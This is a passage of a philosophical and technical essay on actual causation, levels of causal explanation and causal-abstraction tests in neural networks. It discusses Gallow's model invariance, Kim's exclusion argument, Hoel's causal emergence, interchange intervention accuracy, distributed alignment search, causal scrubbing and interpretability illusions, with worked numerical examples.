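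McDonald concludes that causation is relative to a range of background possibilities. We choose the range, but not what causes what within it. The range can also determine how many variables there are. In another example, one switch sends current to either of two lamps. If we hold the wiring fixed, exactly one lamp is on at a time, so a single variable with two values records which one is on. If the range includes circuits with another wire, each lamp has its own variable.

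In the backup network, if B must always be the opposite of A, they are like the lamps on fixed wiring, and Y never changes. If we can overwrite B separately, they are two variables and A is a cause. Anyone who experiments on a network's internal parts has already adopted the wider range, because without intervention the inputs determine every component's value. But in the relay network, the wider range does not decide between P and separate variables B and D. Both descriptions are accurate over that range, and we still need the majority's rule to conclude that A is a cause.

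### Accepting that the verdict is relative to a model

The simplest reply is to accept that the verdict is relative to the model. Halpern and Hitchcock state their definition relative to a model from the outset, so A can without contradiction be a cause relative to {A, B, Y} but not relative to {A, Y}. The verdict is still not arbitrary, because anyone who names the variables, their possible values and the definition can compute it, and others can check the result.

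The same relativity appears outside causal models. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the definition of actual cause to other formal systems, where whether something is a cause depends on the language used. Roughly, A is a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on A given some suitable further condition. In the backup network, that condition is that B is off, and a language that can't describe B can't express it.

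Under this reply, "A caused the yes" is neither true nor false until someone names a model. The reply leaves open which model to use, though knowing what the explanation is for can often settle that. Someone who wants to stop the yes can learn from the model without B that changing A won't work, but they need the model with B to find out what else to change.

### A definition that doesn't depend on inessential variables

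Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, attributes the problem to the definitions of causation instead. Gallow holds that a good theory gives the same verdict in every correct model that contains both the candidate cause and the effect. Gallow calls this model invariance, and argues that the main theories based on causal models, including Halpern and Pearl's, violate it.

For a model to be correct, Gallow requires that each variable's equation be able to produce every value of that variable. If we drop B from the original backup network, Y's equation becomes a constant 1 and can never produce 0, so the smaller model is incorrect and its verdict doesn't matter.

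In the relay network, by contrast, A is B's only cause and Y is its only effect, and A affects Y only through B and D. Dropping B leaves Y = max(1 − A, D), which can be 0 or 1, so Gallow counts B as inessential. The models with and without B are both correct and should give the same verdict. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, their verdicts differ because B can be held fixed only if it is in the model.

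Gallow's theory avoids this by examining one step at a time. To test the step from D to Y, it uses only Y's equation and holds Y's other direct causes at their actual values. We hold B at 0 if B is in the model, and A at 1 if it isn't. Either way, changing D from 1 to 0 changes Y from 1 to 0. Since D depends on A, there is a chain from A to Y, so A is a cause of Y in both models.

Chains of dependence don't always amount to causation, as the example of the boulder and the hiker showed, so the theory needs further conditions. One relies on a distinction between a variable's default and deviant values. In the published version, *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021), Gallow suggests that a cause transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. For simple diagrams of neurons, Gallow assumes that firing is deviant and dormancy is the default, which makes A a cause of the yes.

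It's much harder to say what the default is in a trained network. The candidates are the same replacement values that researchers choose between when they run an ablation. Gallow accepts that a theory like his is incomplete without an independent account of defaults. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, argues that realists about causation have reason to resist adding a normative element such as defaults, and proposes a further condition on apt models instead. The dispute is still open. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own, but argue that theirs fits our causal judgements better.

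The rule about equations also has awkward results for networks. The model with P fails the rule because A can only give P the values (0, 1) and (1, 0). If we remove the other two values, Y becomes constant and the model fails again. But the pairs of hidden units in the equality network never take the value (1, 1) either, and many groups of units in larger networks also have values they never take. Researchers who follow Gallow would have to restrict each group to the values it can reach, which would rule out many ordinary ablations.

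### Actual causes at several levels

Beckers and Halpern left to future work the question of whether actual causation could hold across models, so that an event in a detailed model might cause an event in a simpler one. Later research has found conditions under which causes at two levels correspond, but it uses other definitions of a cause.

In *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. They look for the action that makes an effect true for the rest of a given history, and then for the earlier actions that made this possible. In their example, a robot updates its software, travels to an emergency and carries out a rescue. At the detailed level, "rescue" stands for a short program that either clears rubble or evacuates people. The rescue is the main cause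 of the robot's having helped, the journey is another cause, and the software update is not one.

They prove that the main cause at the higher level corresponds to the main cause at the lower level, given a sound abstraction and two further assumptions. The first is that everything that happens at the lower level is part of some higher-level action. The second is that any relevant fact that is true both before and after a higher-level action stays true during it. For indirect causes, such as the journey, they also assume complete information about the starting state. With a complete abstraction, they prove similar results from the lower level to the higher.

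Banihashemi and colleagues show why the assumption about facts staying true is necessary. Suppose one action makes a fact true, and the next action consists of two steps, the first making it false and the second making it true again. At the higher level, the first action is the cause, because the fact is true at the end of both actions. At the lower level, the second action is the cause, because the fact stays true only after that action's second step.

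The same could happen in a language model if we read off its leading answer after each layer. Suppose the answer is yes after layer 1, no after layer 2 and yes after layer 3. The answer becomes yes for good at layer 3 if we treat each layer separately, but at layer 1 if we treat layers 2 and 3 as a single block.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) has a result for systems that involve chance, and it is closer to the Halpern–Pearl approach. A cause found in an abstract model is also a cause in the concrete one if the abstraction preserves the variables that must agree between the actual and counterfactual runs. In the backup network that variable is B. The model without B fails this condition outright, and the model with P records B's value but doesn't let us hold it fixed while D changes.

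## Whether the cause is the neuron, the group of neurons or the high-level variable

The equality network answers "not alike" on the input (1, 0, 1, 1). We can explain this answer by citing the network's first hidden unit, its first pair of hidden units, or the circuit's variable B₁, which records whether the first two items match. Can only one of these be the cause, or can all three? Philosophers of mind have long debated the same question about brain states and thoughts.

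### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if a low-level state is enough to produce an effect, a high-level state has nothing left to do. Applied to B₁ and the hidden units, the argument has five premises:

1. B₁ can't change unless the units change. Philosophers call this supervenience.
2. B₁ = 0 is not identical to any particular state of the units, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both make B₁ equal 0.
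3. The state of the units is sufficient for the answer, given the rest of the layer.
4. An effect has at most one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined.
5. The answer is not overdetermined, because B₁ and the units are not like two assassins who fire at once.

If all five are true, the units caused the answer and B₁ did not. Kim's argument was about the mind, where more is at stake. *Mental Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that it is hard to see why we should hold people responsible for behaviour that their deliberations and decisions don't cause.

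The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts the main positions by the premise each rejects. Interactionist dualists reject the third premise, that physical causes are complete. Nobody can reject it for a neural network, since the network's weights and input determine everything that follows. Reductionists reject the second premise, compatibilists reject the fourth, and epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion.

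Reductionism is more attractive for networks than for minds. We defined B₁ as a function of two units, so we can say that B₁ = 0 is the same fact as the pair being in one of two states. On this view, B₁ and the units are the same cause, with the units describing it in finer detail.

The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes Kim as allowing at most one "complete and independent causal explanation" for an event. B₁ is not independent of the units, because we can't change B₁ without changing them. By contrast, if two redundant heads each suffice for an answer, we can ablate one and keep the other.

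The exclusion argument also counts against treating neurons as the cause. A neuron's activation depends on electrical states in a chip, and those states are also sufficient for the network's answer. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, notes that exclusion seems to make all causal power "drain away" to the lowest level of physics. Anyone who uses the argument to favour neurons over high-level variables therefore needs a separate reason to stop at neurons.

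### Replies based on what makes a difference

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon named Sophie who pecks only at red things. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021) reports that Yablo held that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not, because any other shade of red would have had the same result. Yablo called this principle proportionality, which means that a cause should contain just enough detail to account for its effect.

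Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, define the proportional cause more exactly as the coarsest description that makes every finer description irrelevant to the effect. By this test, B₁ = 0 is a better candidate than the state (1, 0), because the network would have given the same answer if the pair had been in state (0, 1).

Yablo thought that mental states are related to brain states roughly as red is to scarlet, so the brain state no more excludes the mental state than scarlet excludes red. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* argues that this comparison is weaker than Yablo believed but points to a better answer, on which causal claims are contrastive.

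List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, define a cause as a state that makes a difference to an effect, so that the effect would occur with the state and would not occur without it. Under this definition, whether a low-level state excludes a high-level one varies from system to system, and they derive the conditions under which it does. A high-level cause excludes the low-level state that realises it if the high-level cause is realisation-insensitive, meaning that the effect would still have occurred if a slightly different low-level state had realised the same high-level one. In that case the low-level state made no difference to the effect. They conclude that one form of exclusion supports high-level causes.

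In the equality network, B₁ = 0 makes a difference, since the answer is "not alike" with it and "alike" without it. Whether the state (1, 0) also makes a difference depends on which alternatives we consider. Without it, the pair might have been (0, 1), which leaves the answer unchanged, or (0, 0), which flips it. If we consider both, (1, 0) fails the test and B₁ excludes it. If we consider only the alternative that changes the fewest units, which is (0, 0), then (1, 0) passes and both levels contain a cause.

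So we can apply this test only after deciding which alternatives are close enough to matter, and the network's equations don't settle that. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim relied on a slanted idea of causation, but objects that they put too much weight on whether a high-level property is sensitive to how it is realised. The equality network somewhat supports this objection, since the same variable, on the same input, can count as sensitive or not depending on which alternatives we treat as close.

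Woodward's version avoids the question of closeness. Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them never alters the effect while the high-level variable keeps its value. If we fix B₁ at 0 on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the pair can still be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the network's output is 0.01 either way. The same holds for all 16 inputs, so which unit is active is irrelevant once we know B₁.

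Any constructive abstraction guarantees this kind of conditional irrelevance, but only for the effects in the simpler model and the interventions the abstraction covers. The guarantee doesn't extend to values that no input produces, such as 5 for both units in the earlier example.

Conditional irrelevance means only that someone who knows B₁ can ignore which unit was active, so it doesn't exclude the active unit as a cause.

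### One unit on one input, the pair in general

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden unit is 1 and the second is 0. Setting the first to 0 changes the answer to "alike", so the first unit passes the but-for test.

On (0, 1, 1, 1), the first unit is already 0 and the second is 1. Setting the second to 0 flips the answer. No value the first unit can take would flip it, because a ReLU's output is never negative and a positive value only pushes the network's output further above zero. The network gives the same answer as before, and intuitively for the same reason (the first two items differ), but a different unit is responsible.

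Setting the first unit to zero flips the answer on only four of the 16 inputs, those that begin with (1, 0). Setting the second to zero flips it on only the four that begin with (0, 1). Switching the pair between a matching and a non-matching state flips the answer on every input.

The claim "the first unit caused this answer" is therefore true on one input and false on another. As a general claim about the network, it needs a list of the inputs to which it applies, while the claim about the pair holds without exceptions. These claims are consistent, and an experimenter can verify each. A researcher can flip one answer by changing one unit, but needs the pair for a rule that works on new inputs.

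### Proportionality selects a different description for each effect

Proportionality selects different levels depending on what we ask, so it doesn't determine the level at which a network's causes lie. The equality network is small enough to show why the selected level changes.

On actual inputs, each pair of units in the first hidden layer has three possible states, so the whole layer has nine. For any effect, we can find the proportional description by grouping the states that lead to the same result. In a deterministic network there is exactly one such grouping.

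| Effect | Proportional description of the first hidden layer | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the third unit in the second hidden layer | Whether the first pair matches | 2 |
| The state of the whole second hidden layer | Whether the first pair matches, and whether the second pair does | 4 |
| The answer | Whether the pairs are alike | 2 |

The last row counts against the idea that proportionality favours the algorithm. The coarsest description of the layer that accounts for the answer includes only whether B₁ and B₂ are equal, which is already the answer. Applying proportionality to the whole layer therefore removes the intermediate steps that the three-gate circuit was meant to explain.

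We can recover B₁ by considering the first pair of units alone and letting the second pair vary independently. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the same effect whatever state the second pair is in, and (0, 0) has a different effect, so the proportional description is whether the first pair matches. The rule gives B₁ as the cause only if we have already decided to treat the two pairs as separate parts.

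Eberhardt and Lee use an example from football to show that how precisely we need to describe a cause depends on how precisely we want to predict its effect. To predict the exact spot where a ball will cross the goal line, we may need a very precise description of the kick. A goalkeeper who only wants to know whether the ball is going left or right can use a much rougher one. They recommend choosing the level of detail separately for the cause and the effect, since sometimes only one can be made coarser.

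How well a cause explains an effect also depends on the alternative it is contrasted with. If the only alternative to scarlet is green, then "scarlet rather than green" and "red rather than green" explain Sophie's peck equally well. "Scarlet rather than crimson" does not explain it, because Sophie would have pecked at either. Likewise, the fact that the pair is (1, 0) rather than (0, 0) explains the answer "not alike", but the fact that it is (1, 0) rather than (0, 1) does not.

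A level of a network is proportional only relative to a particular effect, part of the network, set of alternatives and range of inputs. Once we have fixed these, proportionality does give one answer.

### Whether a disproportionate cause is still a cause

Yablo's stronger claim was that "the scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck" is false. Others treat proportionality as a virtue of explanations. On their view, the sentence is true but too specific, because it allows the listener to think that Sophie would have ignored a crimson target.

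The argument for Yablo's reading is that we seem to use "cause" for what mattered, and scarlet in particular did not matter to Sophie. People also correct one another on this point. If someone said a fire started because of a purple match, it would be natural to reply that the colour had nothing to do with it.

But interventionism counts against making proportionality a condition on causation. If an experimenter swaps the scarlet target for a green one, Sophie stops pecking, so changing the target from scarlet can change the effect. The case is clearer in a network, where we can calculate that changing the first hidden unit from 1 to 0 on (1, 0, 1, 1) flips the answer. If we required proportionality, we would have to say that the unit was not a cause, even though changing it and nothing else upstream had changed the answer.

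The weaker reading is therefore better for neural networks. It also accounts for Yablo's intuition. When a sentence leaves out its contrast, the listener tends to supply one, and someone who hears "scarlet" naturally thinks of other shades of red. The sentence is false with that contrast, as Yablo said.

### Causal emergence

Proportionality compares descriptions for one effect at a time. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed scoring a whole system at each level by its effective information, to find the level where its causal relationships are strongest.

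To calculate it, we set the system to each of its n states equally often and record how likely each next state is. We then measure how far the effects of each state differ from the average effects of all the states, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Effective information is the average of these differences, in bits:

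EI = (1/n) × Σ D(effects of state i ‖ average effects)

The score is high if every state reliably leads to a distinct successor. Noise and convergence, where several states lead to the same successor, both lower it. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser description has a higher score than the most detailed one.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it always stays where it is. If we set all eight states equally often, the average effects are spread evenly, with a probability of 1/8 each. The calculation is then:

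Each of the first seven states: log₂((1/7) / (1/8)) ≈ 0.193 bits  
The eighth state: log₂(1 / (1/8)) = 3 bits  
EI ≈ (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads back to itself. This coarse description has 1 bit of effective information, about 0.46 bits more than the detailed one.

Hoel also describes a deterministic system of six AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs were 1. Many of the gates' joint states lead to the same next state. Merging the gates into three larger elements removes this convergence and raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. Neural networks are also deterministic, and many of their states converge in the same way, so effective information could in principle be higher for high-level descriptions of them.

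If it did, the high-level cause would exclude the neurons, which is the reverse of Kim's argument. The 2013 theory has this result because it holds that causation occurs only at the level with the highest score.

### The distribution that the experimenter adds

The eight-state result depends on how often we set the system to each state. In the detailed description, we set it to the eighth state one time in eight. In the coarse description, we set it to each of the two states equally often, so we set it to the eighth state half the time. The two calculations therefore use different experiments as well as different levels of description.

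The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* that we should get the coarse distribution by adding up the probabilities in the detailed one. In the example, we would set the merged state seven times in eight and the other once in eight, and the coarse score would be 0.54 bits, the same as the detailed score. We could instead apply the coarse experiment to the detailed description by setting the eighth state half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen. Both scores would then be 1 bit. The coarse description has no advantage when both levels get the same experiment.

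A similar calculation works for the equality network. Suppose the second pair of items matches. If we set the first pair of units to each of its three states equally often, it carries 0.92 bits of information about the answer. If we set B₁ to 0 and 1 equally often, it carries 1 bit, so B₁ seems stronger. But if all inputs are equally common, the units are in the state (0, 0) half the time and in each of the other two states a quarter of the time, so they also carry 1 bit.

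Hoel's reply, *A primer on causal emergence*, attributes the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Hoel later argued for treating the states at each level equally. His reason was that if a coarse distribution had to follow from a microscopic one, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require weighting the calculation by the atoms in each. Hoel is right that we can study switches without counting atoms, but that doesn't justify subtracting one level's score from the other's when the scores come from different experiments.

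Eberhardt and Lee raise two further problems. One is that maximising effective information can merge states with quite different effects. They give a system with three states and these probabilities of moving between them:

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the theory counts this as emergence, even though it matters a good deal which of the two states the system is in. Eberhardt and Lee compare the merged state to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid that may affect heart disease differently. As with the merged aspirin doses, an intervention on the merged state has no definite effect until someone specifies the mixture. Hoel's definition makes the effect definite by giving every merged state an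 equal share, a choice Eberhardt and Lee call "entirely ad hoc".

Their other problem is that the result can depend on how we divide up time. In another three-state system, the best description of a single step has two states, but the best description of two steps taken together keeps all three. In a neural network, the preferred description could therefore change if we treated every two layers, rather than each layer, as one step.

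Eberhardt and Lee don't think these results refute high-level causation. They recommend judging a coarse description only by the effects of each intervention, without adding a distribution over interventions. That means going back to merging states that have the same or nearly the same effects, and to using different levels of description for different effects.

### Sharing causation among levels

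In the 2026 version of the theory, Hoel no longer looks for a single best level. He replaces effective information with two basic quantities, sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows it. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when some other cause occurs instead. Hoel also uses information-based versions of these quantities, called determinism and specificity. Determinism is high when a state's effects are predictable, and specificity is high when different states have different effects.

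Hoel then merges states step by step, from the finest description to a coarse one, and counts each rise in the combined score as that level's contribution. A high-level description now adds to the causal contribution of the neurons instead of excluding it. Hoel calls a system more complex if the contributions are spread over more levels. Of two similar eight-state systems, the one with more structure at intermediate levels scores 2.56 bits for this spread, and the other scores 1.67 bits.

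This version also addresses the objection about distributions. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, compared over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found cases of causal emergence with every one. Hoel still recommends weighting all states at a level equally, but reports that the gains can remain even when both levels weight states by how often the system actually visits them.

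The gains do survive, but the formula suggests they come only from how the score is normalized. Hoel's combined score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. From the definitions, this equals the information that causes carry about effects divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. In the eight-state system with Aaronson's matched distribution, the detailed and coarse descriptions both carry 0.54 bits. Dividing by log₂ 8 = 3 gives 0.18 for the detailed description, and dividing by log₂ 2 = 1 gives 0.54 for the coarse one, so the whole gain comes from the smaller divisor.

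Sufficiency rises for a related reason, because merging the states also makes the effect coarser, and the detailed cause is just as sufficient for that coarser effect. Each of the first seven states leads to any particular next state with a probability of only 1/7, but it leads to "one of the first seven" with certainty, just as the merged state leads to itself with certainty. Similarly, in the equality network, the state (1, 0) and B₁ = 0 are both fully sufficient for "not alike" when the second pair matches, although they differ in how much someone has to know to predict the answer.

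## Testing an abstraction, and which interventions should count

A claim such as "this network runs the three-gate circuit" covers far more interventions than anyone could try on a large network. Researchers therefore test it on a sample of them, and the result can depend on which ones they include.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

To test an abstraction, a researcher starts with a high-level model and a guess about which part of the network corresponds to each of the model's variables. The researcher then runs both the network and the model on one input, the base, but sets a variable in the model and the corresponding part of the network to the values they take on another input, the source. This is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network and the model give the same output.

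The earlier network with tilted axes is small enough to test completely. It answers yes only if both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂  
h₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂  
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 (yes if above zero)

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.52 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 | −1.20 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 0.08 | yes |

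The high-level model has a variable V₁ that copies x₁ and a variable V₂ that copies x₂, and outputs yes if both are 1. Suppose we guess that V₁ corresponds to h₁ and V₂ to h₂. There are 16 ways to choose which input h₁ comes from and which input h₂ comes from. The network's output matches the high-level model's in 15 of them, so the IIA is 94%. The exception takes h₁ from (1, 0) and h₂ from (1, 1). V₁ and V₂ are both 1, so the high-level model outputs yes, but the network's output is 0.94 + 0.60 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means no.

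*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the reverse case to show that a network can be right on every input and still fail the test. The high-level model's variables are fine, but the guess about where the network represents those variables is wrong.

### Distributed alignment search

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for better coordinates. With (1, 0) as the base, (1, 1) as the source and V₂ as the variable to change, a single intervention goes as follows:

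1. Run the network on both inputs. The middle layer is (0.94, −0.34) on the base and (1.28, 0.60) on the source.
2. Rotate both by 20 degrees, which gives (1, 0) and (1, 1).
3. Replace the base's second coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1).
4. Rotate back, which gives (1.28, 0.60).
5. Let the network finish from there. The output is 0.08, a yes, and the high-level model agrees.

With this rotation, all 16 combinations match, because each rotated coordinate equals one of the inputs.

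In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS tries many interventions, measures how far the network's answers are from the high-level model's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, without changing the network or the high-level model. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

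Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find the three-gate circuit in a trained equality network. In a first layer of 16 units, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search for matches between gates and groups of neurons reached at most 60%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, so the method can fail. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the interventions used for training, so they may overstate how well the alignments would do on new interventions.

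A perfect score can also leave open what a variable represents. In a second experiment, the researchers studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found coordinates that matched a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. So the model had stored the two words there and could work out the relation between them later. A second rotation failed to split the equality network's coordinates in this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed sameness.

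Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the middle layer was far larger than the input. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. The result for large layers seems less reassuring, because DAS found structure there that training hadn't produced. Non-linear alignment maps would make DAS even more flexible.

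In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) applied DAS to a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Their high-level model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To test the variable for the starting month, they copied its coordinates from "six months after October" into "two months after April", which should change the answer to "December". The IIA was above 95% just before the layer-18 MLP and about 80 points lower just after it, where coordinates for the answer appeared instead. This is good evidence that Llama combines the month and the number at that MLP.

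The researchers then copied the answer coordinates from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, but this includes cases where it answered 114 instead of 14. The score therefore depends on which answers researchers count as the same.

### What an IIA of 90% leaves open

IIA is an average, so it doesn't show which interventions failed. With an IIA of 90%, the failures might be scattered at random, or the high-level model might be wrong every time on one kind of input.

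The score also depends on the mix of interventions. In the tilted network, the high-level model outputs yes for only four of the 16 combinations, and the one failure is among those four. A network that always output no would still score 75%. Another four combinations take both numbers from the same input, so they change nothing and only confirm that the network gives the right output for that input. Without them, the score is 11 out of 12, or 92%.

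Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, offer several ways to measure how far an abstraction is from exact. One is the largest error under any intervention in any context. Another averages the error over contexts for each intervention, then takes the largest of these averages. A third uses the probability that the error exceeds some threshold. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the tilted alignment has an average error of 1/16, but its worst-case error is 1, the same as that of an alignment that is always wrong.

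Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while errors on other inputs matter less. To explain a particular output, a researcher should test the high-level model on the input that produced it, whatever the model's average score.

IIA compares only outputs, and several rival high-level models can each score 100%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) nevertheless takes a perfect score for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models.

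### Causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstractions

Other tests accept and reject different hypotheses. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is true. For example, on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), it can switch the equality network's first pair of hidden units from (1, 0) to (0, 1), since both mean that the first two items differ. As we saw earlier, this leaves the output unchanged, so the three-gate circuit passes. An IIA test would also switch the pair to a state that means the two items match, and check that the output changes.

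A locally consistent abstraction has to match the network at each step. To check a step, the researcher translates its inputs into high-level values, applies the high-level step to them, and compares the result with the translation of the network's output. This requires an explicit translation for every intermediate variable, which measuring IIA doesn't require.

| Test | What it checks | A poor hypothesis it can accept |
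|---|---|---|
| IIA | Whether matching changes give the same output | One with an extra mechanism that never affects the output |
| Causal scrubbing | Whether changes that should not matter leave the average result alone | One on which every detail of the input matters at every step, so no change is allowed |
| Locally consistent abstraction | Whether each step gives the right immediate result | One that leaves out a duplicate mechanism |

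For an example of the last case, suppose a network computes a number twice and outputs the average of the two copies, and a hypothesis mentions only the first copy. On ordinary runs the copies are equal, so every step looks right. But if both copies are 4 and we set the first to 10, the network outputs 7 instead of the predicted 10, so the hypothesis would fail under IIA. Conversely, checking each step can expose an extra mechanism that IIA misses.

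Causal scrubbing is stricter than the other tests in one way, because when several later components read the same activation, it can give each of them a value from a different input. It can also be more lenient, because it compares average results, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Whether a hypothesis passes can also depend on how many variables are changed at once. Suppose five identical units each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. A false hypothesis is that two units check whether the number is at least 5, two check whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the network answers yes if at least four units do.

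If we change one unit at a time, the hypothesis has an IIA of 100%, because the other four units still form a majority in the real network and the hypothesis predicts the same answers. But suppose the input is 7 and we set the first two units to the values they take on input 3. Three units still output yes, so the network outputs yes, while the hypothesis predicts no. Geiger and colleagues use definitions of IIA that allow changes to several variables at once, which rules out this hypothesis.

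### A state that no input produces

We saw that the three-gate circuit and the hand-built equality network disagree when the first two hidden units are both set to 5. They can disagree even when each unit is set to a value it takes on some input. If the second pair of items matches and we set both units to 1, the network's output is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which means "not alike", while the circuit's output is "alike".

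No input produces this state, but a researcher who treated the units as separate components could create it by ordinary patching, taking the first unit's value from (1, 0, 1, 1) and the second's from (0, 1, 1, 1).

Geiger and colleagues leave B₁ undefined for such states because they build the map for each group of units from actual inputs. Each state that an input produces gets the value the high-level variable has on that input. If this rule would give one state two different values, the abstraction fails. Because the rule applies to each group separately, how researchers group the units affects which interventions count.

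The mismatch also depends on how we define B₁. The definitions "the units are equal" and "both units are 0" agree on every state that an input produces. Under the second definition, the state (1, 1) gives B₁ = 0, and the circuit matches the network again. If we define B₂ the same way, the two match for every combination of 0s and 1s in the four hidden units. They still differ for some larger values. For example, if p = 1,000 and q = 1, the circuit outputs "alike" but the network outputs 8.01.

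A rule that instead forbade every state of the whole layer that no input produces would be too strict. In the tilted network, 12 of the 16 combinations produce such states, and without them the wrong alignment would have a perfect score.

Beckers and colleagues use room temperature to discuss the same problem. Setting a room to 70°F doesn't usually mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. They suggest assigning a probability to each low-level way of making a high-level change, then calculating the expected error. For a room, the probabilities can come from knowledge of the heater, such as whether a fan circulates the air. But the experimenter makes the change in a network, so the probabilities there have to come from the purpose of the test.

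### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping a direction in activation space can change a model's output through a normally inactive pathway. The researcher may then wrongly believe that the direction carries information the model uses.

A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. On input x, units a and c are both x, and unit d is always 0. The output is c + 2d, so the network outputs x, and a has no effect on the output. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, we replace the base's sum a + d with the source's and keep the difference a − d fixed. On the base, the sum and difference are both 1. Changing the sum to 5 makes a = 3 and d = 2, so the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the same as on the source.

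This works for any pair of numbers, so the direction a + d passes the test. But on ordinary runs the input affects the output through c, whereas the swap works only because it activates d. If we repeat the swap while holding d at its usual value of 0, the output stays at 1.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the alignments. If the reply is right, the definition is a poor way to sort good explanations from bad ones. But the small network still shows that a perfect score on a swap doesn't establish which pathway a model normally uses.

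Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, connect dormant directions to the broader problem of interventions that push activations outside their normal range. A direction that never varies across inputs can change only under such an intervention. They prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually push activations outside the normal range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the axes. For example, suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

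They also found such shifts in practice with three common methods, including Boundless DAS. The methods can still be valid, because a shift may not affect anything a claim is about. For instance, if the next layer ignores the direction of the shift, the shift doesn't undermine a claim about that layer's output, though it may undermine a claim about the individual weights.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful shift in a network that assigns inputs to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Ordinary class A inputs activate one of the first two units, and the third is always inactive. A common way to turn B into A is to add the average difference between the two classes' activations. Doing this to one of the two class B states makes the network output A, but only because the third unit becomes active. A researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced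 the network's usual way of producing A.

Their conclusion that the patch works only through this hidden unit is too strong. When they patch the other class B state, the first unit becomes active, as it does on some ordinary class A inputs. They also report that the effect disappears when they move the patched activations back into the region spanned by the class A activations. But this moves them to the average of the two class A states, which the network doesn't classify as A. Averages of normal activations can be abnormal, so this check doesn't isolate the hidden pathway.

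A shift can also have effects that a test misses. In an extended version of the network, a strong enough context signal can produce a third answer, C. For the first class B state, the threshold is normally 1.25, but the patch lowers it to 0.75. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this change.

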